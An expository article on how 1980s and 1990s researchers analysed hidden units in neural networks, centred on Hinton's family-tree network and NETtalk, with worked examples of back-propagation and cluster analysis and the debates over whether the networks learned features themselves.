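# Hidden-unit analyses of the 1980s and 1990s as early evidence of features in neural networks

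## Hidden units, and how researchers of the 1980s looked inside networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing elements, called units, that send numbers to one another along weighted connections. Between the units that take in the input and those that give the output are *hidden units*. The training data specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not the activity of the hidden units. In the mid-1980s a training method called back-propagation made it practical to train networks with hidden units, and several researchers then examined the trained networks to find out what these units did. Three cases became the best known: Geoffrey Hinton's network for the relations in two family trees; NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to turn English spelling into speech sounds; and Jeffrey Elman's network for predicting the next word in a stream of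 simple sentences. In each of them the hidden activity sorted the inputs into categories that a person could name, such as generations, vowels and consonants, or nouns and verbs, although nobody had programmed the hidden units to do so. The three cases count among the early evidence that neural networks form features of their own, though by 1990 there were already doubts about how much they prove.

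### Units, weights and the need for a middle layer

Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, sets out the arithmetic that most of these networks share. A unit takes the activity of every unit that feeds it, multiplies each by the weight on the connection, and adds up the products. The sum is its total input, x. Through a positive weight the sending unit excites the receiving one, and through a negative weight it inhibits it. Each unit also has a bias, a constant that goes into the sum whatever the input and does the work of a threshold. The logistic function then squeezes the total input into an activity, y, between 0 and 1:

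y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, an input of 2 gives 0.88 and an input of −2 gives 0.12. The curve is a smoothed on-off switch. It has to be smooth because back-propagation uses the amount a unit's activity changes when its input changes a little, and a hard switch gives no useful value for this.

A network stores everything it retains from training in its weights, while its units' activities last only as long as the current input. The *hidden vector* is the list of all the hidden units' activities for one input, and most analyses of the period studied hidden vectors.

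A hidden layer lets a network compute functions that direct connections from input to output cannot. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the two input units connect directly to the output unit. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so its threshold cannot be negative. Each input must also be able to push the output over that threshold alone. The two together then push it further still, so the output wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, show how a single hidden unit fixes this. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on, which neither input unit can indicate alone. It connects to the output with a weight of −2, so when both inputs are on, the output unit receives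 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

That much was clear by the end of the 1960s, but researchers lacked a good rule for training such a unit. The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's trainable pattern recogniser of around 1960, had "feature analysers" between input and output, but the designer set their incoming connections and training did not change them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams therefore deny, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), that these were true hidden units. Hinton says the same of the middle layer in the work of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed what such networks can and cannot compute. Minsky and Papert generally treated the middle layer as fixed, and so avoided the question of how it might learn anything useful.

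### How back-propagation trains a unit that has no target

Back-propagation is a rule for adjusting a network's weights, and Hinton credits Werbos, Le Cun and Parker with finding variants of it independently. Training starts from small random weights because identical hidden units would keep receiving the same corrections. The program presents an input, computes the activities layer by layer, and measures the error as half the sum of the squared differences between the output and the target. A backward pass then computes how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

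Hidden units are difficult to correct because they have no target activity to compare with. If an output unit has an activity y of 0.8 and a target of 0, its error signal is the difference, −0.8, times the slope of the logistic function at that point, y(1 − y) = 0.16, which gives about −0.13. A hidden unit that feeds this output through a weight of 2 receives that signal times the weight, about −0.26. If the hidden unit's activity is 0.5, its slope is 0.25, and multiplying the two gives it an error signal of about −0.06. A hidden unit that feeds several outputs adds up what it receives from all of them before multiplying by its slope. Each weight then changes by the product of a small learning rate, the error signal of the unit it leads to, and the activity of the unit it comes from. Here the weights from active inputs into the hidden unit fall slightly, so the same input will excite it a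 little less next time.

Back-propagation does not specify what a hidden unit should represent. Rumelhart and colleagues trained several networks on exclusive-or, and after 558 sweeps through the four input patterns, one settled on a hidden unit that came on when neither input was on, roughly a mirror image of the design they had drawn by hand. On another task, detecting whether a row of six on-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle, training produced a solution with just two hidden units, which they call much more elegant than any they had thought of. Researchers therefore had to examine a trained network to learn what its hidden units detected, which was unnecessary with a perceptron because its designer already knew what the feature analysers detected.

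### Features and codes

A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit, or a pattern across units, reliably tracks. For example, the hidden unit in the trained exclusive-or network tracks the feature "both inputs are off."

In a *local code* each item has its own unit. Chimpanzee might be (1, 0, 0), gorilla (0, 1, 0) and onion (0, 0, 1). Every pair of items is then equally dissimilar, so the code doesn't show that two of the three are apes. In a *distributed representation* each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit is used in the patterns for many items. *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, uses the apes to explain why this is useful. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weights leading out of the active units change. If the pattern for gorillas shares many of those units, the network's output for gorillas shifts in the same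 direction. With a local code the change would affect only the chimpanzee unit's weights, and the designer would have to add another mechanism to extend it to gorillas.

Hinton warns that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and the vocabulary of the person describing it. A unit that turns on for every vowel is a local code for the concept *vowel* and also part of a distributed code for the letter *a*. The distinction matters for the three famous networks because their designers presented letters, people and words to them in local codes. If the hidden vectors for two words are similar, the similarity cannot come from the input code.

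The encoder, a toy network in the chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues, learned a distributed code through training. Eight input units, one per item, feed three hidden units, which feed eight output units, and the network has to turn on the output that matches the input. Three on-off units have exactly eight possible patterns, one for each item. Training produced a working code that included patterns such as (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), but also (0.5, 0, 0), which uses an intermediate value that the task did not require. The eight items have no properties beyond being different from one another, so trying to name what each hidden unit tracks would be pointless.

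### Three ways of looking inside

One way to look inside a network is to draw its weights. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, credit Hinton with pioneering diagrams in which white rectangles represent positive weights, black rectangles represent negative ones, and the area of each rectangle shows the weight's size. To make their family-tree diagram easier to read, Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so a weight stayed large only if error correction kept restoring it.

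A small network can be understood completely from its weights. In the symmetry network of the 1986 paper, the six weights onto one hidden unit are 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights at mirror-image positions are equal and opposite, so a symmetrical input adds up to zero and the unit's negative bias keeps it off. The sizes are in a ratio of about 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical input can also add up to zero. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, and every asymmetrical input turns on at least one of the two. Larger networks are seldom this easy to read. Shultz and Elman report that most diagrams of network weights are notable for how complex the weights are, and how much they vary between networks that have learned the same problem.

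A researcher can also list the inputs that excite a given unit instead of examining its weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, did this letter by letter for NETtalk's hidden units and found one that responded only to vowels. However, only a few units could be labeled so clearly, and most took part in more than one regularity. A distributed code should produce this pattern, which limits the method. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, acknowledges that the activity of one unit may be uninterpretable in isolation.

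*Hierarchical cluster analysis* compares whole hidden vectors rather than single units. The analyst runs the trained network over its inputs, saves the hidden vectors and usually averages those that belong to the same item, so that each word, or each pairing of a letter with a sound, has one mean vector. The procedure then merges the two closest vectors into a group, merges the next closest pair of vectors or groups, and repeats until all the vectors are joined in a single tree. To measure the distance between groups, Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, which takes the distance between the two members, one from each group, that are furthest apart.

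Four items and two hidden units are enough to see it work. Let the hidden vectors be A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.8, 0.2), C = (0.2, 0.9) and D = (0.1, 0.7). The ordinary straight-line distance between A and B is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. All six distances are:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| B | | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| C | | | 0.22 |

A and B are closest, so they merge first, at a distance of 0.14. Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their most distant members, so the group AB is 1.06 from C and 1.00 from D. C and D are only 0.22 apart, so they merge next. The two remaining groups merge last, at 1.06, which is the distance between A and C. The resulting tree has two short forks on long stems, which means that each group is tight and the two are far apart. If A and B were nouns and C and D verbs, the analyst would report that the hidden layer separates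 nouns from verbs.

The procedure returns a tree for any set of vectors, though, even if they have no meaningful grouping. On the eight hidden vectors of the encoder network, complete linkage yields two groups of four (items 2 to 5, and items 1, 6, 7 and 8), but nothing in the task justifies that division. A tree becomes interesting when its branches match categories that the analyst knows from another source.

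Besides displaying distinctions that mean nothing, a tree can miss ones that the network makes without error. Bullinaria points out in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* that the network never computes a distance between hidden vectors. Its output weights determine which directions in the space of hidden activity affect the output. Bullinaria trained a relative of NETtalk with 300 hidden units until it pronounced all of its 2,998 one-syllable words correctly. The tree of its hidden vectors still put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", as though the network had never learned the exceptions.

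Researchers also used two statistical methods related to clustering. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the hidden vectors vary most, so that vectors with dozens of dimensions can be plotted in two or three. Factor analysis, which *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* applied alongside clustering, describes the activities of many units as mixtures of a smaller number of underlying factors.

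### Three readings of the groups

Rumelhart and colleagues held that the networks had discovered features, because training built hidden units that represent important properties of the domain in order to solve the task. A more deflationary reading is that the groups of words reflect the training data. In support of this reading, Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, got very similar groups directly from the probabilities of which word follows which, and Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered the cluster analyses in the light of related work. The most sceptical reading is that the groups are a by-product of architecture and averaging. It goes back to Tony Plate's warning, which Elman printed in a footnote, that averaging hidden vectors over many contexts could make words of one category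 look alike "even without learning".

Researchers dispute whether the networks discovered features. The claim holds only if three things are true. The structure must be present in the hidden vectors themselves, not only in the tree that somebody drew from them. It must be a result of learning, so a network with random weights should not show it too. And the network must use it to produce its output. Measuring activity is not enough to establish this last condition, because a strongly active unit has little effect on the output if the weight leading out of it is close to zero.

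## The family-tree network and its features for people

Hinton's network is the smallest of the three famous ones, and he could read its features directly from the weights, without cluster analysis. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) wanted a network that would learn its own patterns for concepts. In earlier demonstrations of sensible generalisation, experimenters had picked similar patterns for similar concepts, so they had supplied much of the answer themselves. Other researchers used random patterns, which are easy to analyse but give related concepts no more in common than unrelated ones.

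### The task and the layout

The data describe two families of twelve people, one English and one Italian. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria is married to James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife Margaret and Jennifer's husband Charles have no parents in the tree. The Italian family has the same structure, with Alfonso in Colin's position and Lucia in Victoria's.

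Twelve relations connect these people: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives a person and a relation, such as Colin and has-aunt, and must turn on the output unit of everyone who stands in that relation to that person. With 24 people and 12 relations there are 288 possible questions, but most have no answer. For example, Christopher's father is not in the tree, and Colin has no wife. Hinton used 100 of the remaining 104 questions for training and the other four for testing. Some later accounts count 112 facts because eight of the questions have two answers, which they count separately.

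The input layer has one unit for each of 24 people and 12 relations. Hinton chose this local code because it contains no information about which people are alike. The person units feed a group of six hidden units, and the relation units feed a separate group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which connects through another layer of six to 24 output units, one for each person. Hinton called the layout somewhat arbitrary and wanted only to show that at least one network could do the task.

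The weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. Hinton changed them once per sweep, after the network had gone through all 100 questions, by the rule

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t − 1)

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises, ε is the learning rate, and α sets how much of the previous weight change carries over into the current one. Hinton compares the effect to a ball-bearing rolling downhill through a viscous liquid. For the first 20 sweeps ε was 0.005 and α was 0.5, and after that they were 0.01 and 0.9. Outputs above 0.8 counted as fully on and outputs below 0.2 as fully off, because training toward exact ones and zeros would have made the weights grow without limit.

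After 1,500 sweeps the network answered all 100 training questions correctly. Hinton did not find this very surprising, and the 576 weights between the layers left plenty of room to store 100 answers. He was more interested in whether the hidden units encoded anything sensible, and whether the network could answer the four questions it had not seen.

### What the weights show

Only one person unit is on at a time, so when Colin's unit is on, the input to each of the six hidden units above it is just the weight from Colin's unit, plus a bias if the hidden unit has one. The 24 weights into a hidden unit therefore show how it responds to each of the 24 people. This makes a diagram of the weights much more informative here than in most networks.

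Hinton found that unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes generation, with grandparents at one extreme, grandchildren at the other and the middle generation at an intermediate activity. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. The training data did not explicitly include any of these features, or any indication that a three-valued feature such as generation would be useful.

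Most units other than unit 1 do not encode nationality, so the pattern for an English person closely resembles that for the Italian in the same position. What the later layers learn about Colin therefore also largely applies to Alfonso.

None of the six units that code the person in the question represents that person's sex, which at first surprised Hinton. He explained that the relation already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. For example, Christopher and Penelope have the same son and daughter, and the data include a wife question only for Christopher and a husband question only for Penelope. The network could therefore give them identical patterns without making mistakes. One of the six units that code the relation codes only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relation such as *spouse*, which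 can apply to either sex, would have made the network more likely to code the sex of the person in the question.

The absence of a feature for sex, together with this explanation for it, is some of the better evidence that the features reflect the task. Sex is among the first things a person would look for in a family tree, so Hinton would probably have found it if he had merely been reading familiar categories into the diagram.

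He also avoided the question of whether the network "really understands" what *old* means by treating a unit as a division of the 24 people into two sets, those it is on for and those it is off for, which can simply be listed. On this view, training searches for divisions that make the regularities of the domain easy to express, and *generation* is the observer's name for a division that proved useful.

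### From Colin to his aunts

Hinton calls the way the later layers use these features *micro-inference*. In a micro-inference, a unit responds to some features of the person and the relation and helps determine a feature of the answer. In his example, a unit comes on when the person is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, as has-husband does in this family. The unit then helps turn on *old* in the pattern for the answer.

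Both 1986 papers show the network's activity for the question of who Colin's aunts are. The units for Colin and has-aunt turn on. The six person-coding units then form a pattern that includes *English* and *youngest generation*, while the six relation-coding units encode, among other things, that the answer is female. The central layer combines the two patterns. An aunt is one generation up, so *youngest generation* and has-aunt together give *middle generation*, and *English* carries over because all of Colin's relatives are English. The last hidden layer combines these features into a pattern for the answer, which turns on the output units for the two correct names, Margaret and Jennifer.

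The middle steps in this account are a reconstruction, because Hinton labelled neither the central units nor those in the last hidden layer. The named features are also not quite enough to pick out Colin's aunts, because his mother, Victoria, is also English, female and of the middle generation. Something in the network must separate a parent from a parent's sibling or sibling-in-law, but Hinton did not identify it.

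A micro-inference is efficient because it helps answer many questions, whereas a unit that stored a single fact would help with only one. The step from *youngest* to *middle generation*, for example, applies to questions about the father, mother, uncle and aunt of all four grandchildren in the two families, which make up 16 of the 104 questions.

The narrow layer also matters because its six units are too few to give each of the 24 people a separate unit. As Hinton noted in his 1989 review, this layout forces the network to use distributed patterns. Each person's pattern could still be an arbitrary code, since six on-off units have 64 possible patterns. But with arbitrary codes, the 12 central units would have to handle the questions more or less case by case. Error correction favours codes built from generation and nationality because they let one central unit handle cases that would otherwise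 need many.

pkg.go.dev's *family_trees* (2023), a textbook simulation of the same task, also attributes the systematic codes Hinton found to his small number of hidden units and very long training. In that simulation, the central layer shows a fair amount of structure even before training, when the weights are random, because the questions overlap. All the has-aunt questions, for instance, share an input unit. The inputs behind the person codes that Hinton analysed don't overlap in this way. Before training, each person's code depends on six random weights from that person's own input unit, and nothing in the layout makes two English people's codes more alike than those of an English person and an Italian, so the division by nationality must have come from training.

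### The four held-out questions

Hinton trained and tested the network twice, starting from different random weights. It answered all four held-out questions correctly in one run and three in the other. He counted an answer as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and every other output unit was below 0.5. The gap between right and wrong units was smaller than on the training questions. On all four test questions he displayed, the network also had a slight tendency to turn on the corresponding person in the other family. One would expect this error if the two families share most of their code and little more than the nationality feature distinguishes them.

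Correct answers here require more than counting which inputs go with which outputs. Suppose, as an illustration, that the question of Colin's father were held out (Hinton's paper does not list the four held-out questions in words). In the remaining data, Colin's unit is never on when James is the answer, although it is on with six other people as answers. The has-father unit is on with James only once, when the question is about Charlotte, but twice with Christopher and twice with Andrew. Adding up these counts would put Christopher ahead of James. Hinton notes that in each held-out question the person is negatively correlated with the correct answer, because training paired that person only with other answers.

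This rules out the simplest deflationary account, that the network only tallies pairs. A slightly more sophisticated statistical method might still succeed. Colin and Charlotte have the same mother, uncles and aunts, so a program that measured how similar their answers were could use Charlotte's father as the answer for Colin.

Hinton concluded from the test only that the structure the network had extracted agreed with the structure people attribute to families. He would have liked to claim that the training data implicitly contain the right way to generalise and that the network had found it, but that would require a general theory of how one should generalise from examples, and he knew of none.

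### How far one trained network can be trusted

In two runs on four questions, the network gave seven correct answers out of eight. The 95 per cent interval for the true success rate would run from about 47 to over 99 per cent even if the eight answers were independent, which they are not. Some later accounts omit the run with the mistake. The *Nature* paper by Rumelhart and colleagues and Hinton's 1989 review report only that the network generalised correctly to the four facts. Holding out four facts was also a mild test. Paccanaro and Hinton acknowledge in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* that the 1986 system had problems generalising when many facts were missing from the training set.

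The famous diagram shows the weights of a single network, and Hinton interpreted it by eye. Both 1986 papers label unit 6 as the unit for the branch of the family, but the 1989 review gives that label to unit 4. This may be a slip, or more than one unit may carry the information.

The tidy diagram also reflects Hinton's use of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each change. Without decay, the network reached negligible error after 573 sweeps. Hinton added decay and ran the network for 1,500 sweeps to make the weights easier to interpret. But decay also changes what the network learns, because it is equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared weights. Hinton notes that two units sometimes develop nearly the same weights as a result, each half the size that one unit would need. Two weights of size 1 add 1 + 1 = 2 to this sum, while a single weight of size 2 adds 4,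 so the penalty favours splitting a job between units. Hinton did not publish the corresponding diagram for the network at 573 sweeps.

Re-runs give a better idea of how typical the result is, although none of those described here follows Hinton's procedure exactly. The most systematic is by Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland, in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks*, who trained a modified network from 100 random starting points. They replaced the three hidden stages with one layer of 12 units and gave each family its own relation units, as if one set were labelled "uncle" and the other "zio". The separate relation units made the test harder because the two families had no inputs or outputs in common. In Hinton's network, both families used the same has-father unit, which linked fathers in one family to fathers in the other.

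Lampinen and colleagues then broke the first layer's mapping into 12 components and tested whether each represented corresponding people similarly, comparing the match with 1,000 random reshufflings. All 100 networks had at least one component that matched the families significantly, and the median network had four. By chance alone, about 54 per cent of the networks would be expected to have none. They also found that the families can correspond in a second way, because a tree keeps its shape if it is flipped from left to right and the sexes are swapped. When the relation units are separate, the network has no information about which correspondence its designers intended. The networks learned the flipped correspondence about as often as the intended one.

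Their smaller experiments suggest why sharing happens. In a toy task with two matching sets of letters, about three quarters of the networks learned shared structure. Typically, such a network computed the same answer for both sets, then pushed the answer for the wrong set below zero, so the output units set it to zero. This solution needs only two hidden units, while a purely linear network needs three. The faint activity that Hinton saw in the other family's output units looks like the same suppression, but incomplete.

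These results are stronger evidence for the shared code for the two families than for single units that each cleanly represent one feature. An informal, undated re-run, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, trained ten networks on random splits of the data. Six learned the whole training set, and the average score on the held-out questions was 1.9 out of 4, well below Hinton's. In the network it shows, nationality appears in three of the six person-coding units, generation in two and branch in three, with some units representing two features. The comparison with Hinton is loose because the re-run uses a differently drawn family tree, a different type of hidden unit, a different error measure and no weight decay. The hidden units were changed because training with the original type had stalled near the random starting weights. In another informal replication, *Learning by back-propagating*,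 jerryy33 found units for nationality and noisier ones for generation, but could not interpret some of the other weights.

Nationality and generation turn up repeatedly. The assignment of one feature to one unit looks more like a property of Hinton's particular run, or of weight decay, and a feature can be present in the code without a dedicated unit.

### People the network was never trained on

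People can apply words such as *sister* and *uncle* to a family they have only just heard about. Marcus (1998) argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that Hinton's network cannot, because of the way back-propagation changes weights. More test questions of the same kind could not answer this objection.

The argument depends on what Marcus calls the *training space*, which contains every input whose feature values all occurred somewhere in training, even if their combination is new. Hinton's four test questions were all inside this space because each person and each relation in them had appeared in training as part of other questions. A new person would fall outside it because they would need a new input unit, one that was never on during training.

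Back-propagation scales each weight change by the activity of the sending unit, so it never changes the weights out of a unit that is always off. The new person's weights therefore stay at their initial values, and the network has no basis for placing that person in a generation or a family. The output side has a similar problem, because changes to the weights into an output unit depend on that unit's error. If the person is never a correct answer, training only pushes that person's output unit toward off.

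In Marcus's example, a person who learns that Cain's sibling is Abel knows at once that Abel's sibling is Cain. A network like Hinton's has one output unit for Abel as a possible answer and a separate input unit for Abel as the subject of a question. Training on the first fact changes the weights into Abel's output unit but not the weights out of his input unit. The network can learn both facts if trained on both, but it never learns the general rule that siblinghood is mutual.

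To show that the problem also arises outside family trees, Marcus trained networks to copy a row of ten binary digits. When the training set included only even numbers, whose last digit is 0, the networks failed to copy odd numbers and gave 0 for the last digit. Changing the learning rate, adding hidden units and adding layers did not help. Marcus also tried giving a network broader experience by training it to copy all the numbers and then to reverse the order of the digits, using only even numbers for the second task, but it still did not extend reversal to odd numbers. He accepts that the networks' answer is a reasonable induction, since the last output digit had been 0 in every training example, but objects that people generalise differently.

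Marcus is right about the mechanism, but he goes too far when he describes such a network as a set of independent classifiers, one for each output unit. Only the final weights are independent. The earlier weights receive error signals from all the outputs, which is how the English and Italian families come to share a code. Marcus himself allows that networks with hidden layers can generalise in interesting ways inside the training space. His objection therefore does not apply to the claim that Hinton's network formed features for the 24 people, though it does count against saying that the network learned what an uncle is.

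Hinton's paper contains part of a reply. If the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to code her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too, because the micro-inference applies to anyone with that feature. A randomly chosen pattern for Jane would not work. The knowledge in the later layers therefore carries over to new people once they have suitable codes, but in the 1986 network only further training could provide those codes. How serious a failing this is depends on how much training one allows. A few facts about Jane might be enough to place her in the family, but in Marcus's example a person needs only one fact, and Abel is the answer in that fact.

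Phillips (1998), in *A comparison of learning transfer in networks and humans*, reached a similar diagnosis with a different task. Four nonsense words stand for the corners of a square, and two shapes stand for horizontal and vertical moves between them. After doing several versions of the task, people can correctly predict six of the eight moves in a new version with new words and shapes. They could hardly do better, since they need the first two moves to learn which word is where. Phillips argues that a network that only shares its hidden weights between versions, as Hinton's does between families, gains nothing on the new version. Restricting the hidden units to a minimal set of states would raise the limit to four correct predictions. Connections that run both ways would raise it to five, because what the network learns about a word as an input would also apply when the word is an output.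 Predicting six correctly requires a learning rule that lets the weights compete, so that each word ends up with exactly one corner.

A later model from Hinton's own group also removes the split between questions and answers. In linear relational embedding, Paccanaro and Hinton represent each person as a vector, a short list of numbers, and each relation as a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. If **a** is the vector for Colin and R the matrix for has-father, then training adjusts both until R**a** lands close to **b**, the vector for James. Minimising the distance alone would not work, because the program could make every distance zero by shrinking all the vectors and matrices to zero. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore maximise the probability of the right person relative to everyone else:

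P(**b** | R**a**) = exp(−‖R**a** − **b**‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖R**a** − **v**ᵢ‖²)

The sum in the denominator runs over the vectors **v**ᵢ of all the people, so the right answer has to be closer than the alternatives. During training, the program gradually reduces the denominator's influence until only closeness to the right answer counts.

Paccanaro and Hinton's method generally completed all 112 facts correctly even when 28 of them were left out of training, a far harder test than Hinton's earlier one, which left out four. When they gave each person just three numbers and trained on all the facts, a plane separated the English vectors from the Italian ones, and one of the three numbers was almost a nationality feature. Unit 1 in Hinton's network had made the same division, although the network learned by a quite different method.

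Each person has only one vector, which serves in both questions and answers. When the program learns that Abel is Cain's sibling, it adjusts the same vector that it will use to answer questions about Abel. If training on other pairs has produced a *sibling* matrix that leads back to the starting point when applied twice, the program should also be able to answer that Cain is Abel's sibling. But Paccanaro and Hinton tested only held-out facts about familiar people, and someone who appears in no fact would still have no useful vector.

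Paccanaro and Hinton also noticed that Hinton's network had been tested only on questions that have answers, although 184 of the 288 possible questions have none. The basic version of linear relational embedding always picks the nearest person, so it would name a father for Christopher, who has none in the tree, and would find only one of Colin's two aunts. Paccanaro and Hinton added a "don't know" response and tested the system on all 288 questions. It almost always gave "don't know" when there was no answer, but it sometimes also gave that response some probability when there was a correct one.

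Researchers continue to debate the wider question of whether networks without built-in symbols can learn general relations. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* reports that simple networks learn to recognise equality from fairly little data, and that a harder, hierarchical version needs either a vast amount of data or prior training on the simple version. Researchers now also ask large language models kinship questions about people introduced only in the prompt, as in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026). These models do not need a new input unit for each new relative, so Marcus's argument about untrained units does not directly apply to them.

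## NETtalk and the grouping of letters and sounds

NETtalk has 80 hidden units and takes in seven letters at once, which makes its weights much harder to read than those of Hinton's network. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore used cluster analysis. In the resulting tree, all the vowels were on one side and all the consonants on the other. However, the training targets already separated vowels from consonants, so the network may not have discovered this division itself. Rosenberg corrected this flaw in a second study the same year and still found the division. He then found that counting letters in a dictionary could recover much of the finer structure among the vowels.

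### From letters to speech sounds

English spelling mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but short in "have". DECtalk, a commercial text-to-speech system of the time, looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied rules to the rest. NETtalk had to learn both the rules and the exceptions from examples and store them in the same weights.

Text moves through a window seven letters wide, and the network has to give the phoneme, or distinct speech sound, of the middle letter. The three letters on either side provide context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, 26 for the letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one is on. Silent letters get a special symbol, so "phone" becomes *f*, silence, *o*, *n*, silence.

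All 203 input units feed the 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Five output units represent stress and syllable boundaries. Most of the other 21 represent articulatory features, which describe how a speaker makes a sound. The *b* in "bet", for example, is voiced (the vocal cords vibrate), labial (made with the lips) and a stop (made by briefly blocking the air). A program compares the output with the code for every phoneme and picks the closest.

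The network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed had learned the 1,000 most common English words and produced 95 per cent of their phonemes correctly. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent. With no hidden units, only direct connections from input to output, accuracy levelled off at 82 per cent. Most of the task therefore needs no hidden layer, but the rest depends on combinations of letters, which hidden units can detect. For example, *c* is usually soft before *e*, *i* or *y*.

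Sejnowski and Rosenberg argued that the network could not simply have memorised the dictionary. Its performance after they added random noise to the weights suggested that about four bits per weight were enough, or some 80,000 bits in all, while the full dictionary of 20,012 words needs nearly two million. But the network they analysed had learned only 1,000 words, which would take about 100,000 bits at the same rate, so the comparison is weak evidence about that network. Performance on new words is better evidence. After training on the 1,000 common words, the version with 120 hidden units got 77 per cent of the phonemes right across the whole dictionary.

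### The tree of 79 letter-sound pairs

For any input, about 20 per cent of the 80 hidden units (roughly 16) were highly active, and most of the others were almost inactive. That is far more units than a local code would use, but far fewer than in a code that involves every unit.

To find out what organised these patterns, Sejnowski and Rosenberg clustered the mean hidden vectors of 79 letter-sound pairs, such as *c* pronounced as *k* and *c* pronounced as *s*.

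Vowels and consonants separated completely. Within the vowels, the next most important variable was the letter, so letter-sound pairs with the same letter tended to group together even when the sounds differed. The grouping of consonants was more mixed and depended more on how similar they sounded.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and they could not find units in different networks that did the same job. Yet the three trees had the same hierarchy, though some details differed. The two researchers suggested that neuroscientists, too, should look for constant properties in groups of cells rather than in single neurons or synapses.

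The agreement among the three networks makes it unlikely that the tree was an accident of one set of starting weights. It is weaker evidence about where the tree came from, because all three networks learned the same words with the same targets, and we would expect them to agree on any structure that the words or targets impose. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also gave no numerical measure of how closely the trees matched.

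### Targets that already held the answer

The targets impose a structure. In NETtalk's table of phoneme codes, every vowel turns on at least one of three units for tongue height. No consonant does, except a compound symbol for the start of "one", which combines a *w* with a vowel. Every consonant turns on at least one unit for manner of articulation, such as stop, nasal or fricative.

The number of units that differ between two codes shows how strong this structure is. The codes for *b* and *p* differ only in the voicing unit, and the vowels of "Pete" and "bit" also differ in one unit. But *b* and the vowel of "Pete" differ in four. Back-propagation carries these similarities to the hidden layer, because sounds with similar targets need similar output activity and produce similar error signals. Even if spelling gave no clue to which letters were vowels, one would expect the hidden vectors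 to divide into vowels and consonants once the network had learned the task.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg noticed that the network first learned to tell vowels from consonants, but gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. The targets also explain this pattern. A network that can distinguish only the two classes keeps its error lowest by giving the average code for each class, and the phoneme closest to that average is always the same.

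Verschure (1992) made the objection in detail in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*. He sorted the phoneme codes into vowels and consonants and counted how often each articulatory feature occurred in each group. The features that code about 95 per cent of the vowels code only about 5 per cent of the consonants, and vice versa. He concluded that the designers had built the distinction into the codes and then mistaken it for something the network had found. In a longer chapter, *Connectionist explanation*, he applied the argument to the three matching trees. He argued that the networks were bound to arrive at the same groups because they all had the same targets.

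Verschure's count somewhat overstates the separation between vowels and consonants. He lists "labial", a property of consonants, and "front 1", a property of vowels, as different features, but NETtalk uses the same output unit for both. Vowels and consonants also share the units for the other five positions in the mouth, making six shared units in total. His argument still holds, because the units for tongue height and manner of articulation are enough to separate the two classes.

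He also criticised the statement in the 1987 paper that the network did not start with "considerable 'innate' knowledge" in its input and output codes. This was probably a slip, because when Sejnowski and Rosenberg reused the sentence in their chapter for *Perspectives in Memory Research* (1988), they wrote that the network does start with considerable innate knowledge of this kind, though none specific to English. They had therefore conceded that their codes contained a good deal of phonetics, but they did not discuss what this implied for the tree.

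### One output unit for each sound

Rosenberg's *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* had already answered the objection by 1992. At the suggestion of the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, Rosenberg replaced the articulatory targets with a local code, in which each of 55 output units stood for one phoneme or special symbol. The new network again had a seven-letter window and 80 hidden units. Any two targets now differed in exactly two units, so *b* was no closer to *p* than to the vowel of "Pete". If similar sounds still had similar hidden vectors, the output code could not be the reason.

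The network went through its training words ten times. Rosenberg gives the number of these words as both 11,000 and 16,000, but 16,000 fits his total of 160,000 presentations. After training, the network got 92 per cent of the phonemes and 56 per cent of whole words right. On 1,000 new words, it got 90 per cent of phonemes and 49 per cent of whole words right.

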